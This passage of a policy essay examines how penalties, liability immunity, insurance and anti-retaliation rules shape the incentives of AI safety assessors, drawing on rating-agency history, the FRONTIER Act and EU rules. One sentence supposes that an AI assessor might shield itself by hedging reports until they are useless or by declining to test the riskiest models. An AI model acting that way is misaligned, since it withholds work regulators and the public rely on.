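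These figures show how the quantities depend on one another, but nobody knows the real detection rate for AI assessments, and the gain is uncertain too. If a liability shield made leniency worth $1.4 million to the developer and half of that reached the assessor through its fees, the penalty at 5% detection would have to exceed $14 million. An assessor may also be lenient without noticing, because it likes the people it works with. Fines do little to prevent this, but assigning assessors to developers and repeating their tests can help.

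### When liability silences honest assessors

Penalties can drive out honest assessors when regulators make mistakes. If a regulator sometimes mistakes an honest failure to spot a problem for leniency, and so imposes a $4 million penalty on 2% of honest reports, each honest report carries an expected penalty of $80,000. An honest assessor that earns $50,000 per report would do better to stop working, while a dishonest one with few assets to lose would carry on.

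In July 2010, Congress repealed a rule that had protected rating agencies from being sued as experts when companies quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let their ratings appear in those documents. Some bonds backed by loans could not legally be sold without a rating in them, and Ford's finance company had to postpone a sale. Within days, SEC staff agreed not to enforce the requirement.

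Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the 2010 law, which increased rating agencies' legal and regulatory risks. After the law, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The financial crisis could explain some of the change, but it is consistent with the idea that assessors who fear penalties protect themselves by being pessimistic. An AI assessor could protect itself by adding so many qualifications that its report is useless, or by declining to test the most dangerous models.

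The most direct way to protect honest assessors is not to penalise good-faith errors. Illinois exempts developers' statements about risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no equivalent exemption for auditors, but it doesn't penalise them either. A good rule would protect assessors whose records show that they followed the method they described, disclosed the limits of their work, kept their transcripts and promptly corrected errors they learned about. It would not protect false statements about what they did. Most honest assessors could meet this standard with files they already keep, and a regulator could apply it without deciding whether the test was the best available.

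The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the bill and its regulations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

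Some immunity makes sense. The bill counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A lawsuit on that scale could bankrupt even METR, one of the best-funded assessors, and still leave most victims unpaid. The developer, which has far more money and control over the model, would remain liable. But the immunity appears to cover even an IVO that knowingly lied, as long as the catastrophe destroyed only property. Since the bill also sets no fines for IVOs, an assessor planning to leave the business would have little to fear except prosecution. Congress could remove the protection for knowing falsehoods and keep the rest.

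Insurance can cover honest mistakes up to a fixed amount. It pays victims when a small assessor could not, and it gives insurers a reason to examine how the assessor works before setting a price. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, so assessors who lie still bear the penalty themselves. Because insurers have almost no record of losses from AI assessments, they may charge too much or exclude catastrophes. Many professional policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a regulator that requires insurance should require cover that continues for some years after an assessor closes.

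Assessors also need protection from the companies they criticise. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research about it. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech, but a group with less money might have given in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. A law would be stronger than a promise, and it could void any contract term that stops an assessor from reporting a serious danger to a regulator.

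A developer that blocks or deceives an assessor should face penalties for the bad report that results. The FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO the access it needs. In the EU, a company that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). AB 1405 has no such penalty, so California could remove an auditor whose report was wrong because its client had lied, without penalizing the client. Fines on the company may come too late, as they would have with PIP, which was in liquidation soon after inspectors found the gel. An AI statute could also make executives personally responsible, as American securities law does by forbidding the directors and officers of a listed company to mislead its auditors.
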